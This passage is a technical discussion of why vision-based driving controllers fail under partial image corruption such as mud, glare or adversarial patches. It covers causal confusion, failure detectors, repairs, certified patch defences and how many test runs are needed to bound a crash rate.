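If the corruption hides nothing that a driver needs, there are three main explanations for the crash. The simplest is that an unfamiliar pattern triggered a response that training never corrected, as in the example with b = 50.

Another possibility is that the network responded to a familiar cue in the wrong place. The dark lines that disrupted right turns in CARLA are a likely example, since the network seemed to respond to them partly as it would to a kerb. In that case, the network learned the response itself during training.

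The controller may also rely on a region that merely correlated with the right action in training, a problem known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can imitate the driver by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

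The shortcut barely affects the error on recorded frames. If a braking manoeuvre lasts 30 frames and the light is off only in the first, a network that copies the light is right in 29 of them. This controller can crash with a clean image, but a small corruption could also make it brake wrongly. A reflection that makes the light look lit could cause a needless stop, and dirt over the light could make the car release the brakes too early.

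De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard thought experiment in three Atari games. They added a small digit to the image showing the previous action, then trained networks to imitate expert play. In Pong, the network trained with the digit predicted the expert's actions better than one trained on the original images, but it scored worse when it played. The small, irrelevant digit harmed control even though it was present throughout training and nobody corrupted it.

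They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. Both averages varied a lot, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor performance in use. A good open-loop score therefore can't rule out causal confusion.

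### Telling the explanations apart

Three tests help to separate these explanations:

| Test | Unfamiliar pattern | Familiar cue in the wrong place | Causal confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the region with the same region from a clean training frame in which the driver acted differently | Output returns to normal | Output returns to normal | Output moves towards the other frame's action |
| Mirror or tilt the patch | Output changes with no clear pattern | Output changes as it would for the real cue | Little change, unless the patch now resembles a state the region had in training |
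| Give the corrupted frame to several networks trained from different random weights | Outputs disagree | Outputs tend to share the same error | Outputs tend to share the same error |

The replacement test can also measure how much the controller relies on a region. If the driver steered at angle a in the original frame and b in the other one, and the swap changes the network's output from s to s′, the reliance is

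λ = (s′ − s)/(b − a)

Suppose the driver went straight in the original frame and steered 10 degrees in the other. If swapping the bonnet corner moves the output by 2 degrees, λ is 2/10, or 0.2. A high value is reasonable for a lane edge but suspicious for the bonnet. The tester should average over many pairs, and swap regions between frames with the same steering angle to see how much the pasted edges change the output.

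Mud over the dashboard light could cause a crash because it is an unfamiliar pattern or because it hides a signal that the controller wrongly relies on. The tester can cover the light with a picture of the same light switched off, which removes the signal without adding anything unfamiliar. If the car still releases the brakes, the mud's appearance isn't needed to explain the fault.

De Haan and colleagues also developed a way to find misleading information by letting the network act. They compressed each Atari image into 30 to 50 numbers and trained a network that could work with any subset of them. Even thirty numbers have over a billion subsets, too many to test each one, so they had the network play games with different subsets and used linear regression to estimate how each number affected the score. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. However, it needs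 a network trained to cope with missing information, so a tester can't simply apply it to a finished controller.

### When the car has already drifted

Once a patch has pushed the car off course, the whole camera image may be unlike the training images. This second shift is the usual distribution shift of imitation learning, and removing the patch doesn't undo it.

With an error of 2 degrees at the front wheels and a speed of 20 km/h, the car is 0.39 metres off centre after about 1.4 seconds, which is as far as the Mondeo's side cameras were from its central one. By then the car also points 5.6 degrees away from the lane. If the patch vanishes and the wheels straighten at that moment, the car still crosses the example lane's line 0.8 seconds later unless the controller corrects its course. The frame is clean once the patch is gone, but it shows the road from a position and angle that may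 be rare in the training data.

In a simulator, the tester can measure this by removing the patch when the car is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 metres off centre, and recording the distance at which it stops recovering. The tester can then start a car that never had the patch from the same position, heading and speed. If it also crashes, the unfamiliar view is enough to cause the crash from there. If it recovers but the car with the patch still in view doesn't, the patch is still contributing to the crash.

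If a controller also uses earlier frames, a patch removed from the current frame may still be in its input. AutoVLA's input goes back 1.5 seconds, so the tester should also try removing the patch from all the stored frames at once.

### Detecting unfamiliar frames by reconstruction

Some systems try to detect unfamiliar frames while the car is driving, so that a person or a backup system can take over. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes the detector SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder trains only on normal driving, it should reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately. SelfOracle averages the squared error over all pixels and colour channels, smooths the result over several frames, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

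To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the errors on normal frames and chose an acceptable rate of false alarms. They tested the detector in 72 simulations with three steering networks, using darkness, rain, snow and fog to cause failures. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best version predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions and 12% in altered conditions. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 0.2% and 5%, but the detector predicted only 56% of the failures. The paper's introduction gives a 1% false-alarm rate alongside the 77%, which doesn't match these results.

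All of those conditions change much of the image. A small patch is harder to detect because averaging dilutes its error. Suppose the squared error is 0.25 inside a patch covering 1% of the frame and 0.01 everywhere else. The average is

0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0124

so the patch raises it only from 0.010 to 0.0124. In a tile that exactly matches the patch, the error rises 25-fold.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues give an example gamma distribution of reconstruction errors with a mean of 0.038, which puts the threshold for 1% false alarms at about 0.065. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these errors suggest, a patch covering 1% of the frame can raise the average error by at most 0.01. It therefore can't trigger an alarm on a typical frame unless it also makes the autoencoder reconstruct the rest of the frame badly. A patch with an error of 0.25 would have to cover almost 13% of the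 frame to trigger an alarm on its own.

Scoring each frame by its worst tile instead of the average avoids most of the dilution but causes more false alarms. If a frame has 100 independent tiles and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, 63% of clean frames will trigger an alarm. Keeping the rate for the whole frame at 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per tile. A patch centred where four tiles meet raises the error in each tile only sevenfold, so overlapping tiles would help. Even then, the detector may flag an unusual but harmless advertisement, because an unfamiliar tile doesn't necessarily affect the steering.

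### Saliency maps and disagreement between networks

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) looked for unusual saliency maps instead of unusual images. They measured how much a slight change in each pixel would change the steering, and averaged the maps from 20 noisy copies of the frame. They call the results attention maps, although the steering network, a version of DAVE-2, has no self-attention. They tried three scores: the map's average brightness, the average change from the previous map, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map.

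The detector predicted up to 98% of 349 simulated failures three seconds in advance, with 44% of its alarms correct. But its scores can also miss a local change. If the bright area moves from the lane to a muddy corner without changing the total brightness, the average stays the same, and the score for the change between maps is zero because increases and decreases cancel. The reconstruction error depends on where the bright area is, but it is also averaged over the whole map.

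A later comparison reversed the ranking of the two detectors. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested them on 265 failures and combined precision P and recall R, the share of failures detected, into

F₃ = 10PR/(9P + R)

which penalises missed failures more than false alarms. SelfOracle averaged 75% and ThirdEye 66%. The researchers had changed how they divided the recordings into time windows and chosen the best threshold for each detector, so the ranking seems to depend on such details.

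An ensemble did much better than either. The researchers trained copies of DAVE-2 from different random weights and raised an alarm when their steering outputs disagreed too much. Fifty copies scored 94%. Five scored 90% and took only 2.5 milliseconds per image.

An ensemble is promising for small patches because it measures disagreement in the steering, not an average over pixels that would hide a small change. In the earlier example, the copies with b = 0 and b = 50 agree on every clean frame but differ by 10 degrees when the corner turns black. However, Grewal and colleagues tested weather and faulty networks, not patches. An ensemble could also miss causal confusion, because every copy may learn to brake when the dashboard light is on.

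### A newer test with coloured strips

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on CARLA images with whole-frame blur, faint ghost objects or coloured strips. The strips are closest to partial corruption, although they aren't confined to one small region. A detector trained only on clean images separated the blurred images from clean ones perfectly, but it did no better than chance with the ghost objects and only slightly better than chance with the strips.

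The researchers' own detector compares three cameras with overlapping views, and the current frame with the previous one. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, which came from a route not used in training. But the training and test data contained the same three kinds of corruption, so the result is only weak evidence of how the detector would respond to mud. Comparing cameras should still help with dirt on one lens, because the neighbouring camera shows part of the same scene without it. Comparing consecutive frames may help less, since dirt that stays in place appears in both.

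### Is every such crash an out-of-distribution failure?

One could argue that every crash caused by a patch is an out-of-distribution failure, which would make these distinctions unnecessary. The reasoning is that a controller drives well on frames like those in its training data, so if a patch makes it crash, the patched frame must be unlike them.

The claim that a controller crashes because the corrupted frame is out of distribution can be tested if "out of distribution" means a kind of frame that was absent or very rare in training. If it means any frame that the controller handles badly, the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Under the first definition, being out of distribution is not enough to cause a crash. In the NAVSIM experiments, random patches were probably as unfamiliar as optimised ones, but they barely changed the collision rates of three of the four planners.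 The red blob in CarRacing was also new to the controllers, and two ordinary controllers drove almost as well with it as without it.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain which way a controller will steer. The dark lines in CARLA were probably unusual, but their resemblance to a kerb is what predicts that the car would turn left.

Causal confusion is a harder case for the argument. In the dashboard example, the training data includes frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, because each braking manoeuvre begins with one. The network can therefore make its first mistake on a familiar kind of frame. The view becomes unfamiliar only after the network fails to brake and the car gets too close to the pedestrian with the light still off.

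Researchers disagree about how to describe such failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier paper attributed them to a shift in the inputs caused by feedback from the controller's own actions, rather than to causal confusion. That explanation fits the later frames in the dashboard example, but not the first mistake. It also doesn't fully explain the inertia problem, in which a controller that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car usually stays stopped. The controller may never move off from a junction, even though a stationary car there is an ordinary input.

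Two thirds of the failures in the ThirdEye experiments came from deliberately faulty networks driving in the same sunny conditions as in training. These failures show that a controller can fail without unusual weather or image corruption. They are weaker evidence that the frames were in distribution, since a faulty network may drift into unfamiliar views before it leaves the road.

It can be hard to tell whether a corrupted frame from a real drive is out of distribution. In *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested controllers on a Lexus and found that failures were more common at a sharp turn where direct sunlight and reflections from snow badly corrupted the image. The training data covered different seasons, weather and times of day, so low sun may not have been rare in it. The glare may instead have hidden the road,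 in which case a human driver using the same image could also have failed.

The argument is most convincing for something like mud in a corner that was clean in every training frame. Even then, the tester should run the replacement test before concluding that the controller failed because the mud was unfamiliar. A controller that relies on that corner could also fail when the corner contains something familiar.

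## Repairing the controller and testing the repair

A repair should match the cause found in testing. Retraining on muddy images won't help if the mud hides the only view of a parked car. Adding a second camera is needlessly expensive if the dirt covers only a part of the bonnet that the network never needed.

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The network receives a region it doesn't need | Crop the region or fill it with a constant colour | The controller loses anything useful that appears there |
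| An unfamiliar pattern changes the steering | Train on corrupted frames | More training, and possibly weaker reactions to real objects |
| Damaged features influence the plan too strongly | Give damaged regions less weight | Extra computation, and training data that marks the damage |
| The network copies a misleading cue, such as a dashboard light | Hide the cue in training and in driving | Possibly larger errors on recorded frames |
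| The corruption hides something the car needs | Add a sensor, or detect the blockage and slow down | Hardware, false alarms and needless stops |
| A wrong output takes the car out of its lane | Add rules that check the output | Slower driving, and a need for reliable information to check against |

### Removing regions the network doesn't need

Cropping is the easiest repair. If the software removes a region before any other processing, dirt there can affect the steering only through the camera itself, for example by changing the exposure. The Passat's software already cropped the top and bottom of each frame, but mud still stopped the car.

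A tight crop can remove parts of the image that the controller needs. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a bump that pitches the car by 1 degree shifts the image by about 17 pixels, so a crop that ends exactly at the horizon on a flat road can cut off the road ahead. A controller that has to obey traffic lights also needs much of the sky.

Corners are awkward to crop because the input has to stay rectangular. The software can instead paint the corner the same grey in every frame, in training and on the road. The network needs retraining because a grey corner would be unfamiliar to the original network. The tester can then put random values in that corner of the camera image and check that the output doesn't change, as for any region that shouldn't affect it.

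### Retraining the Passat's network

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic corruptions would help the Passat handle real ones. They kept the clean training images and added one corrupted copy of each, choosing the type and severity at random, which roughly doubled the training set. They left the network's design and the training procedure unchanged.

They then drove the full 450-metre route three times with each network in each of five conditions, alternating between the networks. The table gives the number of completed runs.

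| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. In mud, the original network failed all three runs and the retrained network succeeded in all three. If the two networks were equally good and the runs independent, this split would happen one time in 20. The chance of the same split in both mud and raindrops would be one in 400. Clean driving also improved, with the average distance from the normal drives falling from 1.18 to 1.02 and the steering becoming smoother.

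Corruption still seems to have affected the retrained network. Its average distance from the normal drives was 1.34 with mud and 1.47 with raindrops, although these figures may cover different stretches of the route from the figure for clean images.

The experiment has two larger limitations. Three runs per condition are too few to show that failures have become rare. The team also trained and tested on the same street, so the network may have learned to recognise its position from the clean part of the image and recall the steering for that position. Changes in season and parked cars make it less likely that the network relied on memory alone, but a test on a new street would provide stronger evidence.

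It is also unclear which part of the retraining helped. The corruptions included splatter, raindrops and sun glare, so the real conditions weren't entirely new to the network. Many of the other corruptions changed the whole frame. Giving one copy of the network the same amount of extra training on clean images, and another the same amount on localised corruptions only, would help separate these effects.

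Training of this kind can also teach the wrong behavior, because it normally pairs a corrupted image with the steering that a driver chose from a clear view. If the corruption covers a parked car, the network learns to steer around a car that the image doesn't show, which only works where the car's presence can be inferred. If the controller also sets the speed, it may learn to keep going when a careful driver would slow down. The engineer should leave out corruptions that fail the content criterion, or change the target to slower driving.

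### Giving damaged regions less weight

A controller could instead estimate which parts of its image are damaged and rely on them less. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built such a controller for a car with a front camera and lidar. For the camera, it works as follows:

1. During training, software corrupts a clean image and records a mask M, which runs from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a destroyed one.
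2. The network processes both versions of the image. For each pixel it predicts the type of object and the distance, each with a variance V that estimates how unreliable the prediction is.
3. Training pushes the variance on the corrupted image towards V·exp(3M), where V is the variance on the clean image. The target for a destroyed pixel is therefore about 20 times the clean value, and for a half-damaged pixel about 4.5 times.
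4. The software combines the variances into a grid of 5 by 22 cells and keeps the highest value in each cell, V̄.
5. It multiplies the image features in each cell by exp(−ηV̄), where η is a positive number learned in training. If η were 0.1, a clean cell with V̄ = 1 would keep 90% of its strength and a damaged cell with V̄ = 20 would keep 14%.
6. Another pair of weights divides influence between the camera and the lidar, and the network plans four waypoints from the combined features.

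On the road there is no mask, so the network has to recognise the damage from the image alone.

Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the input, or about 0.9% of the image, so the method can in principle discard a small smear and keep everything around it. But the network computes its features before it weights them, and in a deep convolutional network the damaged pixels also affect the features in neighbouring cells. Step 5 weakens those features only if their own variance rises.

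The camera and lidar weights respond more to widespread damage than to a small patch. They depend on the 25th percentile of variance across the cells, and a smear over a tenth of the image may hardly change that value.

### Results in CARLA

Tao and colleagues compared their controller with TransFuser, which uses attention to combine camera and lidar features but does not estimate damage. They ran both controllers three times on each of 36 CARLA routes, which averaged 1.5 km. For each route, they chose one fault at random and applied it to every frame. With the camera corrupted, their controller had a driving score of 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser.

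The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Under the rules given by Sahu and colleagues, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60. A score of 42.6 is still poor, but it doesn't measure how often the car crashes.

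The scores varied by 6 or 7 points between runs, so the gap of 10.5 points is only about twice its standard error. Similar gains with the lidar corrupted (8.5 points) and with both sensors corrupted (13.7 points) make chance a less likely explanation. But if TransFuser wasn't also trained on corrupted images, some of the gain may come from training on them rather than from the weighting.

Three of the eight camera faults were confined to part of the image: patches of noise, overexposed spots, and ellipses that imitate mud or debris on the lens. The other five, such as motion blur and low light, affected the whole frame. Tao and colleagues give no separate driving score for any fault, so we can't attribute the 10.5 points to better handling of confined faults. They observed that confined faults tended to make TransFuser collide, while whole-frame faults tended to make it leave the road, but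 they give no counts.

The confined faults weren't especially small either. In training, the mud-like ellipses had an average mask value of 5% to 30% over the whole image. In a check of the variance estimates at high severity, the average mask value was 59%. The estimated variance rose to nearly 12 times its clean value, so the network detected the damage, but the camera's share of the influence fell by only 0.02.

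A separate test used elliptical blockages and randomly scattered pixels. With about half of both sensors' input damaged, the median waypoint error was around 1.3 metres without weighting, 0.4 metres with only the camera and lidar weights, and 0.3 metres with the cell weights as well. This is some evidence that weighting individual cells helps. But the researchers pooled the results for the two kinds of damage, and waypoint error doesn't show whether the car would crash.

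The method needs a lidar sensor and detailed labels for objects and distances, which a simulator provides automatically but a real car doesn't. Training took about 78 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and each frame takes 34 milliseconds to process, slightly too long for a camera running at 30 frames a second. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, and not against adversarial patches. An attacker could look for a pattern that steers the car while keeping the estimated variance low.

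*RECLAIM* (2026) describes a way to reduce the influence of a patch without retraining. The method uses a robot controller's attention to choose suspicious regions of the image, alters them and checks how the controller's actions change. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it restored performance under four kinds of patch attack. The check on the actions is important because attention can miss the cause of an error.

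### Extra sensors and rules

Extra sensors help most when the corruption hides something. A second camera a short distance away can capture what a spot of dirt on the first camera's lens blocks, and lidar can detect a parked car hidden by a smear in the image. Neither helps much if the network still relies on the damaged view, so the controller needs retraining with each sensor corrupted in turn.

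Rules can stop a wrong output from reaching the wheels, as the GPS rules did when Wong and colleagues attacked two CARLA controllers. But such rules often make the car drive more cautiously. Sahu and colleagues compared TransFuser with Interfuser, which has a safety controller after its network, on one 1,130-metre route. With clean images, TransFuser finished the route without an infraction, but Interfuser drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time after 74% of the route.

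With the strongest coloured strips in every frame, TransFuser covered only 0.3% of the route, while Interfuser finished it with a driving score of 60. Both systems failed when every frame was strongly blurred, with driving scores of 0.1 and 1.5. Sahu and colleagues credit the safety controller for Interfuser's better results, although the two systems also differ in other ways. The results are also noisy, since Interfuser finished the route in most of the corrupted tests but not with clean images.

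A rule can also use the network's uncertainty. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) applied this to OpenPilot's lane centring in a simulator, with dirty road patches like those of Sato and colleagues. The method reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55% to 91%. A deviation of 1 metre would shrink to between 9 and 45 cm, so whether the repair prevents a crash depends on the patch and the width of the lane.

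### Detecting a blocked camera and slowing down

When the remaining image isn't good enough for driving, the car should warn the driver, clean the lens, slow down or stop. The detectors for unfamiliar frames could trigger these responses, but most average over the frame and may miss a small corrupted patch.

Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD², sorts each set of camera images into one of four classes: clean, blur, ghost objects or coloured strips. The blur imitates the effect of sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, and the strips imitate the effect of electromagnetic interference. AD² has no class for mud or an adversarial patch. The attackers in the test didn't know about the detector.

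AD² is small and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but at 95% confidence the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 decisions a second, that would be up to about 120 false alarms an hour. Requiring the alarm to persist for a second would remove many of them. That delay is acceptable for dirt that has settled on a lens, but a car may already have driven over a mark on the road by then.

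Relying on one detector is risky. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) tested four defences against five attacks, and no defence detected all five.

Detection has to lead to a safe action, which Sahu and colleagues leave to future work. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 0.9 seconds, while a 2-degree steering error takes 2.1 seconds to carry it to the lane line. From 100 km/h, the same braking takes 4.6 seconds to stop the car, but an error of half a degree carries it to the line in 0.8 seconds. At motorway speeds the car therefore needs a second source of steering while it slows down.

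### Proving that a patch can't change a label

The evidence for all of these repairs comes from tests, so a new patch may still defeat the repairs. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the output on a particular image, whatever its pattern. Most certified patch defences protect image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

PatchGuard combines small receptive fields with masking. If each feature depends on a region r pixels wide and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

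(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

features in each direction. For r = 17, s = 8 and a patch 32 pixels wide, the limit is 6, so the patch can affect at most 36 features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 676 of them. Suppose each feature gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier averages the scores. The patch can then change a label's average by at most 36/676, or 0.053. It can't overturn a lead of more than 0.107, even if it lowers the leading label and raises its rival.

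Small receptive fields make the classifier less accurate because each feature is computed from only a small part of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the better version of PatchGuard correctly labelled 54.6% of clean images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That version could guarantee the right label for 26.0% of the images against any square patch covering 2% of the image.

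PatchCleanser works with any classifier and hides parts of the image instead. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one must cover the whole patch. For a patch of width p and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. With a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions in each direction, the defence uses 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

The classifier labels the image once with each of the 36 masks. If all the labels match, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they don't, it tests each mask that gave a minority label by keeping that mask in place and adding every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask labels match the minority label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

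The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first-round mask hides the patch, and the classifier labels that masked image correctly, so the first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong one. If a first mask leaves any of the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide it and the classifier will give the correct label, so a wrong minority label can't be accepted. If the first mask hides the patch, all the second-round labels are correct. The defense therefore always returns the correct label.

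A defence by Xiang and colleagues guaranteed the right label for 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the engineer assumed, and scattered dirt is harder to handle. On a sample of 500 images, the guarantee covered 63.2% against one 2% patch but 45.8% against two 1% patches.

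The defence is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image. A car travels 3.7 metres in that time at 20 km/h and 19 metres at 100 km/h. Using fewer masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but it also reduced the guaranteed share to 44.3%.

### What is missing for steering

Unlike labels, steering angles vary continuously, so the angles computed from differently masked images will rarely match exactly. A certificate for steering therefore needs a tolerance, and errors within that tolerance can still build up over many frames.

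A bound on the steering can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose each of DAVE-2's 18 positions produced its own steering angle, limited to 10 degrees either way, and the controller averaged them. A patch 10 pixels wide in the centre of the image reaches nine of the positions. It could change each of their angles by up to 20 degrees, and so move the average by up to 9 × 20/18 = 10 degrees. If the receptive fields were 15 pixels wide instead of 61, the patch would reach at most three positions and could move the average by up to 3.3 degrees, which is still enough to take a car out of its lane in a couple of seconds.

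Recent defences such as *MRCert* (2026) still certify labels. The closest extension to driving is a defence for robot arms, which Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, designed for vision-language-action models. It compares the action A₁ that the model chooses with one mask in place with the actions A₂ that it chooses after adding each possible second mask. It certifies A₁ only if

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ τQ

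for every second mask, where d is the difference between the actions, Q is the usual difference for that pair of masks on clean images, and τ is a tolerance set from clean runs. One of the second masks must hide the patch. A certified action is therefore close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

The defence certifies a run only if every decision in it passes. A certificate guarantees success at the task only if every run made up of such actions would succeed. In simulation, one model completed 94% of tasks under patch attacks, all of them with a certificate. Another completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with a certificate. On a real robot arm, a patch reduced success from 9 trials in 10 to 4. With the defence, the arm succeeded in 6, 3 of them with a certificate.

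The extra condition would be hard to meet on a road, because a pedestrian can be as small as a patch. Suppose the model brakes when it sees a pedestrian and drives on when a mask hides them. If the first mask leaves the pedestrian visible, one of the second masks will hide them and change the action, so the defence can't certify braking. If the first mask hides the pedestrian, the model drives on wherever the second mask is placed, so the defence could certify driving on, which is the dangerous action. A driving version would need another way, such as lidar, to tell a small hazard from a small attack.

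Certification is also slow. With an 8 by 8 grid of masks, even an action that passes at the first attempt needs 65 runs of the model, or 0.65 seconds per decision at 10 milliseconds each. Large vision-language-action models usually take longer per run. Lu and colleagues also set the tolerance to let up to half of all clean runs go uncertified. A robot arm can often wait or try again, but a moving car needs a safe action for every uncertified frame.

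### Retesting the repaired controller

The failure that prompted the repair is the easiest case to fix and the least informative one to repeat. A full retest should cover the following:

1. Repeat the original failure from several starting points to confirm that the repair works at all.
2. Use types of corruption that the engineers kept out of training. If they trained on synthetic splatter, test with real mud, scratches and reflections.
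3. Put the corruption in new places and use new streets. If training included mirrored images, moving dirt from the left side to the right may not be a new test, so change its height and size as well.
4. Run a fresh worst-case search against the complete repaired system, including any new rules, masks or detectors, with at least as many trials as before.
5. Repeat the clean drives, and count lane departures, needless stops and late braking as well as crashes.
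6. Put real hazards in the places where training used irrelevant objects, and check that the controller still reacts to them.

The new search matters because training on a patch can teach the network to resist that patch but few others. *IPG* (2025) checks for this in an object detector by testing it on the patches used in training and then attacking the retrained detector again. Testing only on the old patches would not show whether the detector resists new ones.

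Before the retest begins, the engineers should decide what counts as a pass. If the controller fails and they change it again, the old test cases have helped shape the new version, so the next retest needs new cases and a new count of runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a controller crashes in a share p of runs. The chance of n independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

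p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the upper limit on the crash rate at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a crash | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The three completed runs in mud are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Even if all 12 of the retrained Passat's runs in bad conditions came from the same mix of conditions, the limit would be 22%. The original network failed in 11 of 12 runs, so these results are good evidence that the retrained network is better, but they can't show that it is safe.

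If there is one crash in n runs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. A tester who wants to show a crash rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 runs if there are no crashes, or about 470 if there is one crash. On the Passat's route, a run at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds, so 300 runs would take almost seven hours of driving, plus the time to return to the start and renew the mud. Showing a much lower crash rate will usually require a simulator, with enough real drives to check that the simulator gives similar results.

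The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions of interest. Three hundred drives past the same parked cars with the same smear on the windscreen mostly test that smear on that street. The tester should vary the dirt, route, light and traffic between runs, and report separate limits for conditions that matter on their own, such as low sun. The limit doesn't apply to the worst-case search, because its trials are chosen to find failures rather than sampled at random from the conditions the car will meet.
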